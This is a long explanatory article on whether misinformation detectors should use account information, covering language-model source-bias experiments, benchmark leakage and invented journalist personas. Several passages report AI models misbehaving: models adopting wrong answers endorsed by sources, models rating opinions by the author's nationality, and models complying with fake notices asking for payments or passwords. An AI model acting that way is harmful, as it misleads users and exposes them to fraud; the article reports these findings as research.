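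The smoothing formula handles a cold account more simply, by giving it the platform's average of 5%. An operator who found that 10% of new accounts' posts were false might prefer to start them with 20 imaginary posts, two of them false. That would be more accurate on average, but the witness in Iloca would begin with twice the usual score and need 20 checked, correct posts to bring it down to 5%. On a platform with one label for every five accounts, the account might not last long enough to have that many posts checked.

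## Language models that read the account beside the post

An operator using a smoothing formula can see how much a lack of history counts against an account, because somebody chose the 20 imaginary posts and decided how many of them were false. A general language model has no such setting. Models like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Grok estimate the probability of each possible next word. A platform can use one as a detector by putting a post and its author's profile into the prompt and asking whether the claim is true. Any effect that the word "nurse" in the profile has on the answer comes from billions of weights that developers trained for other purposes. Nobody turns the profile into numbers or fits a weight to that word.

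Asking the model to explain its verdict doesn't reliably reveal that effect. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications. When they added a sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

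### Changing only the profile

A better method is to give the model the same post several times with different profiles. The researcher assigns the profiles, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from them. The profile's effect is harder to isolate in data from a real platform, because cooks and executives post about different things.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) used this method to test whether models doubt people with lower-status jobs. The study took short claims that PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false, such as the false claim that "Connecticut's take on slot machines is 25 cents on the dollar", and attributed them to invented posters. The posters had random ages, jobs, origins, follower counts and fact-checking records, as well as irrelevant details such as a star sign and a favourite colour. The lower-status posters were service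 workers and manual labourers, and the higher-status ones were accountants, executives and physicians.

The prompt ended by asking whether the claim was true or false. Instead of recording only the answer, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

p = P("False") / (P("True") + P("False"))

The "job gap" is how much higher p is for a lower-status poster than for a higher-status one making the same claim. AlDahoul and Zaki measured it in probit units, which magnify differences close to 0% and 100%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.01 probit units is about 0.4 percentage points.

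Developers first train a base model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. The researchers compared six families of models before and after post-training, using 1,792 claims, to find out where any such doubt came from. They also measured how much post-training changed the models' reactions to star signs and other irrelevant details, and counted a change in the job gap only if it was clearly larger than those changes.

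Two models passed this test, Tülu-3 70B (a change of 0.021) and OLMo-2 32B (0.023). Both were trained with versions of Tülu-3, an openly published post-training recipe. The recipe seems to be responsible, because Meta's own post-training of the same base model Tülu-3 70B uses changed the gap by only −0.002. The changes in the two affected models amount to less than one percentage point, although two earlier runs on OLMo-2 gave 0.043 and 0.033, or up to 1.7 and 1.3 points. In OLMo-2, the effect almost disappeared when the occupation was on a labelled card instead of in a bio.

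To test OLMo-2 more closely, the researchers wrote versions of each poster that differed only in the job, such as line cook, warehouse lead, accountant and vice-president of a logistics company. On 400 new claims, the gap went from −0.009 in the base model to +0.014 after post-training. A lower-status job had nudged the base model towards "true", but it nudged the trained model towards "false". A simple program could read the job from the model's internal activity almost perfectly at every stage, so the model had not become better at registering it.

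The reversal appeared when the model was trained on example conversations. AlDahoul and Zaki searched all 866,138 conversations and found no single source that explained it. Only 0.43% of the users' messages mentioned lower-status jobs, and even fewer attributed a claim to someone with a named job. A developer who read the training data looking for prejudice would probably have missed the cause.

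"Suspicion" overstates the effect on verdicts. At every stage, about 2% of the pairs got different verdicts. The base model's differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points and the trained model's were balanced, so post-training mostly removed a slight advantage for those posters.

### Seven deployed models and the effect of a bad record

On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki ran a similar test on seven commercial models, using 800 claims. Most of these models don't reveal their word probabilities, so the researchers asked for a rating from 0 (certainly true) to 100 (certainly false) and a separate one-word verdict. A positive gap in the table means more doubt about lower-status posters. The last column instead compares a poster with no fact-checking history with the same poster when two earlier posts had been rated false.

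| Model | Job gap | 95% interval | Did a bad record clearly change one-word verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 points | −0.42 to 0.14 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 points | −0.36 to 0.12 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 points | −0.95 to −0.29 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 points | −1.45 to −0.01 | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 points | −0.67 to 0.28 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | −0.024 probit | −0.042 to −0.007 | Yes |
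| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.08 points | −0.44 to 0.60 | No |

None of the seven models showed more doubt towards lower-status posters. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear difference after correction for the seven comparisons, and it was slightly more lenient towards those posters.

A model that ignored the account entirely would also have shown no job gap, so the researchers included the bad record as a positive control, to check that the test could detect an effect where one should exist. All seven models passed this check on the main measure. Two earlier false posts raised the ratings of six models by 1.3 to 7.0 points and GPT-4o's probability of "False" by 0.69 probit units. These effects are much larger than any of the job gaps, so the models were using the account and giving more weight to its record than to the poster's job.

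The control failed for three models on one-word verdicts. Their answers barely changed with the account's record, even though the record is relevant, so the lack of a job effect on their verdicts is weak evidence of fairness.

It is harder to tell whether the models reacted to the record by the right amount. Under the illustrative prior of 20 posts used earlier for track records, two false posts out of two triple the odds of falsehood, which turns an even chance into 75%. GPT-4o's shift would do about the same, while the other models moved much less. But AlDahoul and Zaki assigned the records at random, so a bad record in their test was no evidence that the claim was false, and the experiment can't show how far a record should move a model. It also doesn't show that the models treat cold accounts neutrally, since "no fact-check history" was the baseline.

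Other models also respond to a source's track record. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, along with a source endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy on previous questions rose. In another test, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions in that test were correct, so a model that adopts few of them may be rejecting good ones as well as bad ones.

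### Nationality and gender

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found much larger effects, but they measured agreement instead of truth. They had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contentious topics, then had the same models rate their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or a language model.

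When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of models. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. It fell most for DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On the same political topics, it fell 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 points for OpenAI's o3-mini.

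One reason seems to be that the models rated how well an opinion suited its supposed author. DeepSeek's model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its generated explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. This would be a serious fault in a detector, but the experiment doesn't show that it happens when a model checks a fact.

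*Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested whether the gender form of a speaker's job title changes language models' verdicts on whether a statement is true. It used 8,243 PolitiFact statements and gave each speaker's job title in a neutral, a male and a female form, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six models had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Depending on the model, 9.8% to 35.1% of statements got different verdicts across the three forms, and 6.5% to 23.6% got different verdicts between the male and female forms.

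Much of this may be randomness. The researchers used settings under which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They ran every prompt five times but don't report how often answers to the same prompt differed. If a model labels a statement false in 90% of runs, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. For comparison, AlDahoul and Zaki submitted their Claude verdict prompts twice, and 3–4% of the verdicts changed even though the profiles stayed the same.

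Random changes should mostly cancel out, so the net direction is more informative. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B called statements false about 2.3 percentage points more often when the speaker was male. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 leaned the other way by less than one point, and GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant lean. Some of the prompts were also odd, such as one that attributed a campaign statement to a "Former Female President", although no American woman has held that office. GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict on the neutral form differed from its verdicts on both gendered forms more than twice as often as either gendered form differed from the other two, so the presence of words like "male" or "female" may have mattered more than which one it was.

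### What fact-check requests on X can show

X users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post by tagging the bot in a reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

Because these data are observational, the pattern could mean that the Republican posts were less accurate, that the bots judged posts more harshly because Republicans wrote them, or both. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people have produced the same pattern, which favours the first explanation without ruling out the second. Separating these explanations would require resubmitting the same posts under accounts with different politics.

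Users' choices of which posts to check also complicate the comparison. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans. This could bias the result in either direction, because people might query a wider range of Republican posts, including accurate ones, or pick out the worst. *Request a Note* (2025) found that Republicans' posts were also more likely to receive a community note after a request, but warned that partisan selection may be partly responsible. Requested posts certainly differ from typical posts on X. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok rated 51.4% of 19,042 posts true and the rest false, whereas Science Feedback found misinformation in only about 11% of the X posts it sampled.

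The bots' verdicts are also imperfect measures of accuracy. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API did better than the bot.

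AlDahoul and Zaki randomly assigned party labels to the posters of 552 politically neutral claims, and tested only models with published weights. Post-training moved two models towards doubting posters labelled Republican more than those labelled Democrat, and moved OLMo-2 in the opposite direction. They didn't test Grok or Perplexity, so it is still unknown whether either bot treats the same claim differently depending on the poster's party.

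### When the profile is evidence

The slot-machine claim is about a public statistic, so Connecticut's gambling records can settle it whether a cook or an accountant posted it. The account may help a little before anyone checks those records, and it matters most when the model has looked up the least. Suppose, for illustration, that the claim has an even chance of being false and something in the profile has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The profile then raises the probability that the claim is false to 60%. If the records multiply the odds by 50, that probability becomes 98.7% with the profile and 98.0% without it.

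AlDahoul and Zaki's prompts contained no evidence about the claims, and the deployed models made many mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called more than two thirds of the true claims false when no account was shown. Looking up the claims would help these models far more than adjusting how they respond to a job title. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes research in which giving models relevant summaries of PolitiFact articles raised the best macro-F1 score from 0.27 to 0.90. Such summaries come close to giving the model the answer, and they exist only for claims that someone has already checked, but a model should use them when they are available.

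When someone in Iloca posts a first-hand report that water is coming up the street, there may be nothing to check it against for an hour. Its credibility then depends on whether the author is in Iloca, can see the street and has reported honestly before. Status is a poor guide to any of this, since a line cook in a seafront restaurant is a better witness than a vice-president in Santiago. A job is relevant if it puts someone in a position to know, as when a nurse reports that a ward has run out of beds. As photographs and tide measurements arrive, whether the author was in a position to know should count for less.

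First-person claims, such as "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" in *Unequal Verdicts*, also can't be judged without knowing who is speaking. AlDahoul and Zaki excluded these claims, which makes their test cleaner but limits it to cases where the profile should matter least. None of these experiments tested whether models give the account more weight when judging an eyewitness report than when judging a statistic.

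Language models may wrongly discount eyewitness accounts. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media when sources conflicted, but reversed this preference after a less credible source's claim was repeated several times. A model that behaved the same way might have favoured the Chilean authorities over the witnesses in Iloca, but accepted the Valparaíso rumour because it was widely copied.

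One possible rule is that source information may affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but not its verdict. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. The researchers gave models a claim with several pieces of evidence, each labelled by how trustworthy its source was, then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. Confidence and requests for more searching almost always changed as intended. But the swap also changed 4–23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to 50% of those from a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking.

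Most of the changes were to or from "not enough information", which is sometimes a sensible response to a less trustworthy source. Others reversed the verdict. When Su and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt and advised the model to search more if all the evidence came from low-trust sources, verdicts changed more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. So an operator who wants a verdict that doesn't depend on the profile can't rely on telling the model to ignore it.

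### Hiding the account until the evidence is in

Leaving the profile out of the prompt at first is safer. Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting so that the suspect's letters don't influence what the expert sees in it. *Biased and Biasing* points out that even relevant information can have this effect, so the order matters as well as the content.

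A language model can follow the procedure more strictly than a person can:

1. Give the model the post without the account, and let it search for evidence.
2. Record its estimate of the probability that the post is false.
3. Show it the relevant parts of the account and record a second estimate.
4. Send the post to a human reviewer if the two estimates differ widely.

If a model assesses a post first without the account's profile and then with it, the difference between the two estimates shows roughly how much the account contributed. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, an article about Germani and Spitale's research, similarly recommends running each question with and without the source. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), hiding the names of genes and companies from a model changed 16% of its top 20 drug targets and 35% of its top 20 shares, but the model still recovered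 the same number of validated drug targets.

The main objection is that the first step can fail for the posts where the account matters. Without the author's location, a model that reads "the water is in our street" can't identify the town to search for. A detector could first separate first-hand reports from claims about public facts, and give the model the location from the start only for first-hand reports. But it will sometimes sort posts wrongly, and a false location would then make a false eyewitness report seem more credible.

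Hiding the profile also leaves the first estimate only partly blind when the post itself reveals something about its author. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated dialect speakers with stereotyped traits even when the only clue was the way they wrote. A model may recognise a politician's well-known statement without being given a name.

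Asking a model for an early estimate can change what it does next. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models false notices asking for things such as payments or passwords. The models carried out the harmful requests 15 percentage points more often when the researchers didn't first ask them to rate how credible the notices were. A two-step check may therefore produce a different final verdict from a single prompt with the same information.

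The operator also has to choose what to reveal in step 3. Twitter used aliases to hide who had written a note on Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, but a public page still showed the writer's past notes and their ratings, according to Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program*. A detector could likewise receive an account's track record without the owner's name, gender, nationality or job. If the post is a first-hand report, the detector could also receive the account's location.

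An operator can keep the track record out of the language model's input and combine it with the model's estimate afterwards. For illustration, if the model puts the probability of falsehood at 30% without seeing the account, and the account's record triples the odds, the result is 56%. The operator can then see and change how much weight the record gets. But if the model recognised the author from the text, or found the author's earlier false posts while searching, the calculation would count the same record twice.

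## Whether reported accuracy holds outside the benchmark

In the last calculation, an account's record tripled the odds that a post was false. Using that factor is justified only if someone has measured it and it still applies. Researchers usually measure such effects on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled posts that many teams use to compare detectors. The result is useful elsewhere only if the relation between accounts and falsehood also holds for other accounts, later dates and new topics.

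A benchmark can give a high score even when the relation doesn't hold. The usual cause is leakage, which means that the test data contain information that reveals the answer and would be missing in real use. Account signals are open to leakage in four main ways:

- The same accounts appear in the training and test data.
- Researchers split the stories at random instead of by date.
- They collect the profiles after the event.
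- They take the truth labels from the source that the detector is supposed to judge.

### A classifier that memorises accounts

Suppose a collection contains ten accounts with 20 posts each. Five accounts have 18 false posts and two true ones, and the other five have the reverse. A researcher trains a classifier on a random 80% of the posts. The classifier is only a lookup table that lists each account's name and its most common label in the training posts. It scores about 90% on the remaining posts, because every account in the test set is also in the table. If the researcher instead leaves two accounts out of training and tests on those, the table has no entry for them, so the classifier has to guess and its accuracy falls to 50%.

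A platform that hosted only those ten accounts could still use the table as a crude set of track records. But the 90% accuracy is not evidence of how well the classifier would judge an eleventh account, because the table contains no information about what unreliable accounts have in common.

A model can still identify accounts after their names are deleted. Probably only one account in a collection has exactly 48,213 followers and registered 2,317 days ago, so a decision tree can single it out with a few splits. The word vector of an unusual bio, or an account's position in a follower network, can identify it just as well.

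Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured this effect with websites instead of accounts. They used a large collection of news articles, each labelled with its site's rating. A language model given the title and text was 97% accurate on a random split, but its average accuracy was 80% when the test articles came from sites absent from training. Accuracy across the five runs had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so the score depended heavily on which sites the researchers held out.

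Even knowing only whether an account appeared in the training data can help on some benchmarks. In the GossipCop test set that Karnam and colleagues used, 39% of stories were false when the training data included most of the people involved, and 82% were false when it included some of them but no more than half. A program that called the first group true and all other stories false would have been right 66% of the time, compared with 51% for calling every story true. It would have used no information about whether these people were reliable. One likely explanation is that GossipCop's true stories all came from a single outlet, whose regular sharers appear repeatedly.

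### Random splits and repeated stories

Most rumour benchmarks contain many posts about the same few events, so a random split puts posts about the same event in both the training and test data. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, retested text classifiers on four popular benchmarks, training them on older posts and testing them on newer ones. The table shows the F1 scores of BERT, a widely used language model, at telling rumours from other posts.

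| Benchmark | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 88% | 53% |
| Twitter16 | 92% | 47% |
| PHEME | 85% | 74% |
| Weibo | 91% | 88% |

On the two smallest collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the classifier did about as well as guessing when tested on posts newer than its training posts. Near-duplicates explain part of the drop. When the posts were split at random, 61 of the 232 test posts in these two collections were nearly identical to a training post, and BERT classified 60 of those 61 correctly. When the posts were split by date, only nine of the 230 test posts were nearly identical to a training post.

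Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, traced the repetition to how researchers built the collections. The researchers chose newsworthy events, searched Twitter for keywords and, for Twitter15 and Twitter16, gave every post they found the label of its event. Twitter15 contains 80 posts about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and 78 of them include the words "paul walker". A classifier can label these posts correctly by associating the name with the label "true".

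Wu and Hooi then put all the posts about each event on the same side of the split. On Twitter16, the best accuracy among eight existing detectors fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. The task has four classes (true, false and unverified rumours, and posts that aren't rumours), so guessing would score about 25%. One of the eight detectors, which models users' credibility, scored 41%.

These drops could come from the text, the account data or both. To help separate the two, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on the words of each post together with profile fields such as the follower count, the badge and the number of past posts. On Twitter15, splitting by date reduced its accuracy from 74% to 41%. With the profile fields alone, accuracy was 38% whether or not the data were split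 by date. The leakage from repeated stories was therefore mostly in the text.

The classifier that used only profile fields performed about the same with a random split as with a split by date, but it was nearly useless for detecting false rumours. Its F1 on false rumours was 0.05 with the random split and 0.04 with the split by date, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 on posts that weren't rumours. According to Wu and Hooi, the dataset's creators had added news from verified media accounts to balance the classes. The classifier had probably learned to recognise news organisations.

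### Shortcuts in the text alone

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but isn't reliably connected to truth. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how much detectors rely on shortcuts in a post's wording. For example, they arranged the data so that most false items in the training set were negative in tone and most true ones positive, then reversed the pairing in the test set. A detector that relies on tone will do worse than guessing on that test set.

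One study tested seven detectors on 16 datasets. In one version, a language model rewrote the items to make them more positive or negative without changing their claims. The five trained detectors averaged 77% to 80% accuracy on the original items and 9% to 19% on the rewritten ones, although three of them were designed to resist this kind of bias. Two small language models that were prompted but not trained on the data went from 54% and 59% to 52% and 53%. They had no chance to learn to rely on tone, but they were not much better than guessing even on the original items.

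None of these detectors used account data, so the results are not evidence against account signals. One set of tests came closer to the subject by having the language model write as a young or old person, or as a man or a woman. But expert readers could hardly tell which author the model had been told to imitate, so the small drops in accuracy are weak evidence of how detectors respond to authors.

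The method would work well for account signals. A researcher could train a detector on data in which most false posts come from old accounts, then test it on data in which most come from new accounts. A larger drop in accuracy would mean the detector relied more on account age.

### Profiles and records from after the event

Registration dates may have looked so informative in Shu and colleagues' work partly because researchers downloaded the profiles years after some of the stories appeared. Other fields change because of the post itself. If a false story goes viral and brings its author 20,000 followers, a profile downloaded a month later shows a following the author did not have when posting. A detector trained on that profile may learn to associate large followings with false stories, but the next author will still have a small following when the detector has to classify the post.

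A track record can leak the answer if it includes the verdict on the post being tested. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a review of 248 papers on misinformation detection, identifies the speaker credibility scores in popular fact-checking datasets as a serious source of leakage. If a speaker's only checked statement was rated false and is in the test set, the record reveals its label. The leak is smaller for a speaker with 20 checked statements but can still raise the detector's score.

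*Network-based Fake News Detection* (2019) calculated each user's susceptibility to fake news from the training stories alone, which kept the test labels out of the users' records. Users with no history in those stories got a neutral value. Under a random split, though, some training stories may be newer than the test story, so a user's record could include falsehoods that the user shared a year later. Even with a split by date, the researcher has to check when each verdict appeared, because a detector running in April could not have used a June fact-check of a March post.

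### Labels that describe the source

Splitting by date gives little protection when the labels depend on who published the post. In the older of the two collections that Mu and colleagues used from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, the false rumours came from the platform's fact-checking service and the other posts came from mainstream news sources. A classifier using only profile fields reached 89% accuracy with a random split and 94% when the test posts were newer than the training posts. Mainstream news organisations will still have badges and large followings next year, so a classifier that recognises them will keep scoring well, but it would be much less useful for deciding which of two ordinary users is right.

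Two studies of news articles show that testing on familiar sources can hide how poorly a detector works elsewhere. Verma examined a collection in which all the real articles came from one news agency. Classifiers lost almost no performance when tested on later articles from the same collection, but on LIAR, a separate set of short political claims, their ROC AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) built a large benchmark to test several kinds of change separately. Their detector had particular difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of publisher, while changes from year to year within the same publishers mattered less than they had expected.

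Bot detection has the same problem, and its datasets are easier to examine because account features do much of the work. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, trained very small decision trees on 11 collections of Twitter accounts labelled as bots or humans. Most did nearly as well as the best published models, and the questions they asked revealed why:

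- **TwiBot-2020:** Asking only whether an account had a verification badge gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best model. The makers of the dataset had automatically labelled every verified account as human.
- **Caverlee-2011:** A tree that relied heavily on the registration date was 91% accurate. Very few of the spam accounts had existed for more than a month when the collecting began.
- **Cresci-2017:** Asking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters.

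Rules like these seldom work on accounts that someone else collected. Hays and colleagues trained a larger model on nine of ten datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. For six of the ten, the average of its accuracy on bots and its accuracy on humans was between 52% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model did best on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

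A bot is not necessarily unreliable, so these results don't measure misinformation detection directly. But many misinformation researchers use bot detectors to clean their data, as Shu and colleagues did. Any errors in deciding which accounts are human then carry over into their findings about who shares false stories.

### Lists of known trolls

About 40 of the papers in Xiao and Mayer's review try to identify suspicious accounts instead of false posts. Some use profile data, such as the bio, picture and account age. Others use behaviour, such as what the account posts and which posts it comments on. Most of the security and social science papers in this group discuss Russian trolls or other state influence operations, and train their classifiers on published lists of such accounts.

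Xiao and Mayer call many of these targets "tautological" because the papers in effect define a troll as an account that behaves like a troll or interacts with known ones. A classifier trained on a list of known trolls learns what those accounts have in common, perhaps a set of favourite forums, and finds others with the same habits. It will label accounts from an operation that works differently as ordinary users. All the methods that started from such a list reported accuracies above 80%, but the test accounts usually come from the same list, so the scores don't reflect these misses.

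The investigators who compiled the original lists had better evidence than the classifiers use, because they examined accounts by hand and sometimes had information from platforms or governments that they could not publish. The lists also record who ran an account but not whether its posts were true.

To see how such a detector works in practice, Xiao and Mayer reran TrollMagnifier, a 2022 system for finding Reddit accounts that resemble known Russian trolls. Its developers supplied the code and the processed data, and the published results held up. The original paper had strongly implied that the system detected accounts acting together. In fact, it used only six totals for each account:

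- comments on posts that trolls had also commented on
- comments on posts that trolls had started
- direct replies to trolls' posts
- replies to trolls' comments on trolls' posts
- two measures of posting under the same title as a troll.

The data included no timestamps, so Xiao and Mayer could not tell whether accounts had acted in coordination. Without account names, they also could not check whether the accounts the system had found looked like trolls.

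When Xiao and Mayer examined the features separately, only the first was consistently more than 60% accurate, and most of the others were no better than chance. Anyone active on a popular forum will sometimes comment on the same posts as a troll. The features may work better together, since the complete system reproduced its published score. Even so, Xiao and Mayer suggest that people checking accounts by hand might do as well or better.

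### When account history passes a harder test

Some account signals remain useful on later data. Karnam and colleagues found that account history helped detection when they tested on later Reddit posts, and the follower-network detector of Monti and colleagues lost little accuracy over several months.

Wu and Hooi showed that existing detectors did badly on new events, then turned to account history. Their method combines the text of all of an author's posts in the collection into a description of that author's style, and adds it to the analysis of each post. When no event appeared in both the training and test data, the method reached 62% accuracy on Twitter15, 65% on Twitter16 and 46% on PHEME, which was 19, 21 and 3 points better than the best earlier detector. It also scored 61% to 64% when they trained it on one of the two Twitter collections and tested it on the other.

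They argue that authors are consistent, and show that for most authors in Twitter15, nearly all their posts have the same label. An author with only one post in the collection will always look consistent, so the pattern means little unless most authors had several posts. Mu and colleagues report that every rumour spreader in their datasets, including these two Twitter collections, is unique. This is hard to reconcile with a method that gains so much from combining an author's posts.

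Wu and Hooi split the training and test data by event but not by author. An author whose training posts were all labelled true could therefore appear in the test data with a post about another event, and the model could recognise the author's style and repeat the label. The model may be making a sound inference about a careful author, or it may only be identifying one of the media accounts that the dataset's makers had added. Reporting results separately for authors who do and do not appear in the training data would help show how much of the gain depends on recognising authors.

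Recognising accounts can be a legitimate way to detect misinformation, because the same accounts are active on real platforms every day. In the Italian COVID-19 data described earlier, nearly all the later low-credibility retweets involved at least one previously seen account, so a detector that recognised accounts could have been useful. The detector's score is misleading when researchers present it as the accuracy to expect on accounts that were not in the training data.

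How much an account's history helps also depends on the topic. *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (2020) compared users who shared celebrity stories in GossipCop with users who shared health stories in HealthStory. In GossipCop, 38% of users had shared only fake articles. In HealthStory, only 10% had, and 74% had shared both real and fake ones. Knowing who shared a story therefore helps much less with health news than with celebrity gossip, and the graph models had more difficulty learning useful descriptions of users who shared health stories.

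### What a convincing test requires

A researcher who wants to show that account signals will help on a real platform should do the following:

1. **Use later dates.** Every test post should be newer than every training post, and track records should include only verdicts that fact-checkers had published before the test post appeared.
2. **Include unseen accounts.** The results for accounts that were absent from training should appear separately from those for familiar ones.
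3. **Save profiles at posting time.** The detector should receive the follower count, badge and bio as they stood when the account posted.
4. **Judge the post itself.** Fact-checkers should label each post individually, if possible without seeing who wrote it. First-hand reports are an exception, because the author's location may be part of the evidence.
5. **Keep a realistic base rate.** If 5% of posts on the platform are false, the results should show how the detector performs at 5%, even if the training data are half false.
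6. **Compare with the alternatives.** The same posts should go through a detector that uses only their content, one that also searches for evidence, and one that has the account as well.

Account signals can look more valuable than they are when the baseline is a weak text classifier. If a detector that searches for evidence already catches 80% of false posts, researchers should measure how many more it catches with the account data added, at the same rate of false alarms. It is also worth testing a rule based on a single field, as Hays and colleagues did. If a verification badge alone predicts nearly as well as the full model, the researcher should find out how the dataset came to have so many badges in one class.

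Testing at realistic base rates requires fact-checking many posts. If 5% of posts are false, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 false ones. With a measured recall of 80%, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a modest benefit from account data. Reducing the margin to 3.5 points would take about 10,000 checked posts. Fact-checkers can reduce the number of checks needed by checking a larger share of the posts that look suspicious and a smaller share of the rest, then weighting the results to match the platform. If they check one in two suspicious posts and one in 50 of the others, each suspicious post they check counts as two and each other post they check counts as 50.

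Splitting data by date is still not standard. UPFD, a benchmark for detectors that use the past posts of people who share a story, comes with a random split, according to *Nothing Stands Alone* (2022). Xiao and Mayer found that fewer than 5% of the papers in their review tested a method in real time, and that those papers reported steep drops in performance.

Outside researchers also have trouble getting the data. Xiao and Mayer looked for the code and datasets behind 50 papers, 36 of which had analysed tweets. They found complete methods or data for 14. They then contacted 27 authors. Nine replied, and six supplied code or part of a dataset. Twitter had ended its old arrangements for data access, which made the search harder. Hays and colleagues left out two bot collections because the public versions contained only account identifiers, and too much time had passed to download the profiles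 again.

Karnam and colleagues could not afford to retrieve the GossipCop tweets from X, so they used numerical versions that other researchers had prepared. They could not run their language model comparisons on GossipCop because those models needed the original text. A live test would capture posts and profiles at the right moment, but it would need continuous platform access, which is expensive on X.

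## How accounts are made to look reliable

Even a careful live test shows only how account signals work before anyone has a reason to fake them. Profiles and follower counts are mostly easy to fake, which weakens the case for using them as evidence. A track record takes more effort to fake, but people can acquire one without earning it.

### Invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an operation, apparently run from Iran, that invented seven Western journalists. One of them, Ervin B. Hoskins, had accounts on X and Instagram and a bio that began "an American freelance writer", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A bio is easy to write, but the operators also gave their journalists published work, which is harder to dismiss. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the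 seven names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026.

NBC News counted at least 21 of the articles, by four of the invented authors, in Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Articles also appeared on Daily Kos, an American political site, in its community section, where anyone can post without review.

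Checking the journalists' bios against evidence outside the platform could have failed in this case, because a search for their work would have found real articles on real sites. A detector that took its truth labels from website ratings would also have given each article its outlet's rating.

OpenAI found that campaigns borrowing the reputation of established outlets by placing stories in them apparently reached more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. One of these outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators also produced batches of social media comments, but these drew few likes, views or replies.

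Location data contradicted the Hoskins account's bio. X's transparency panel showed that the account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's showed that it was based in Iran. But many sellers of fake accounts offer a way to evade such labels, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

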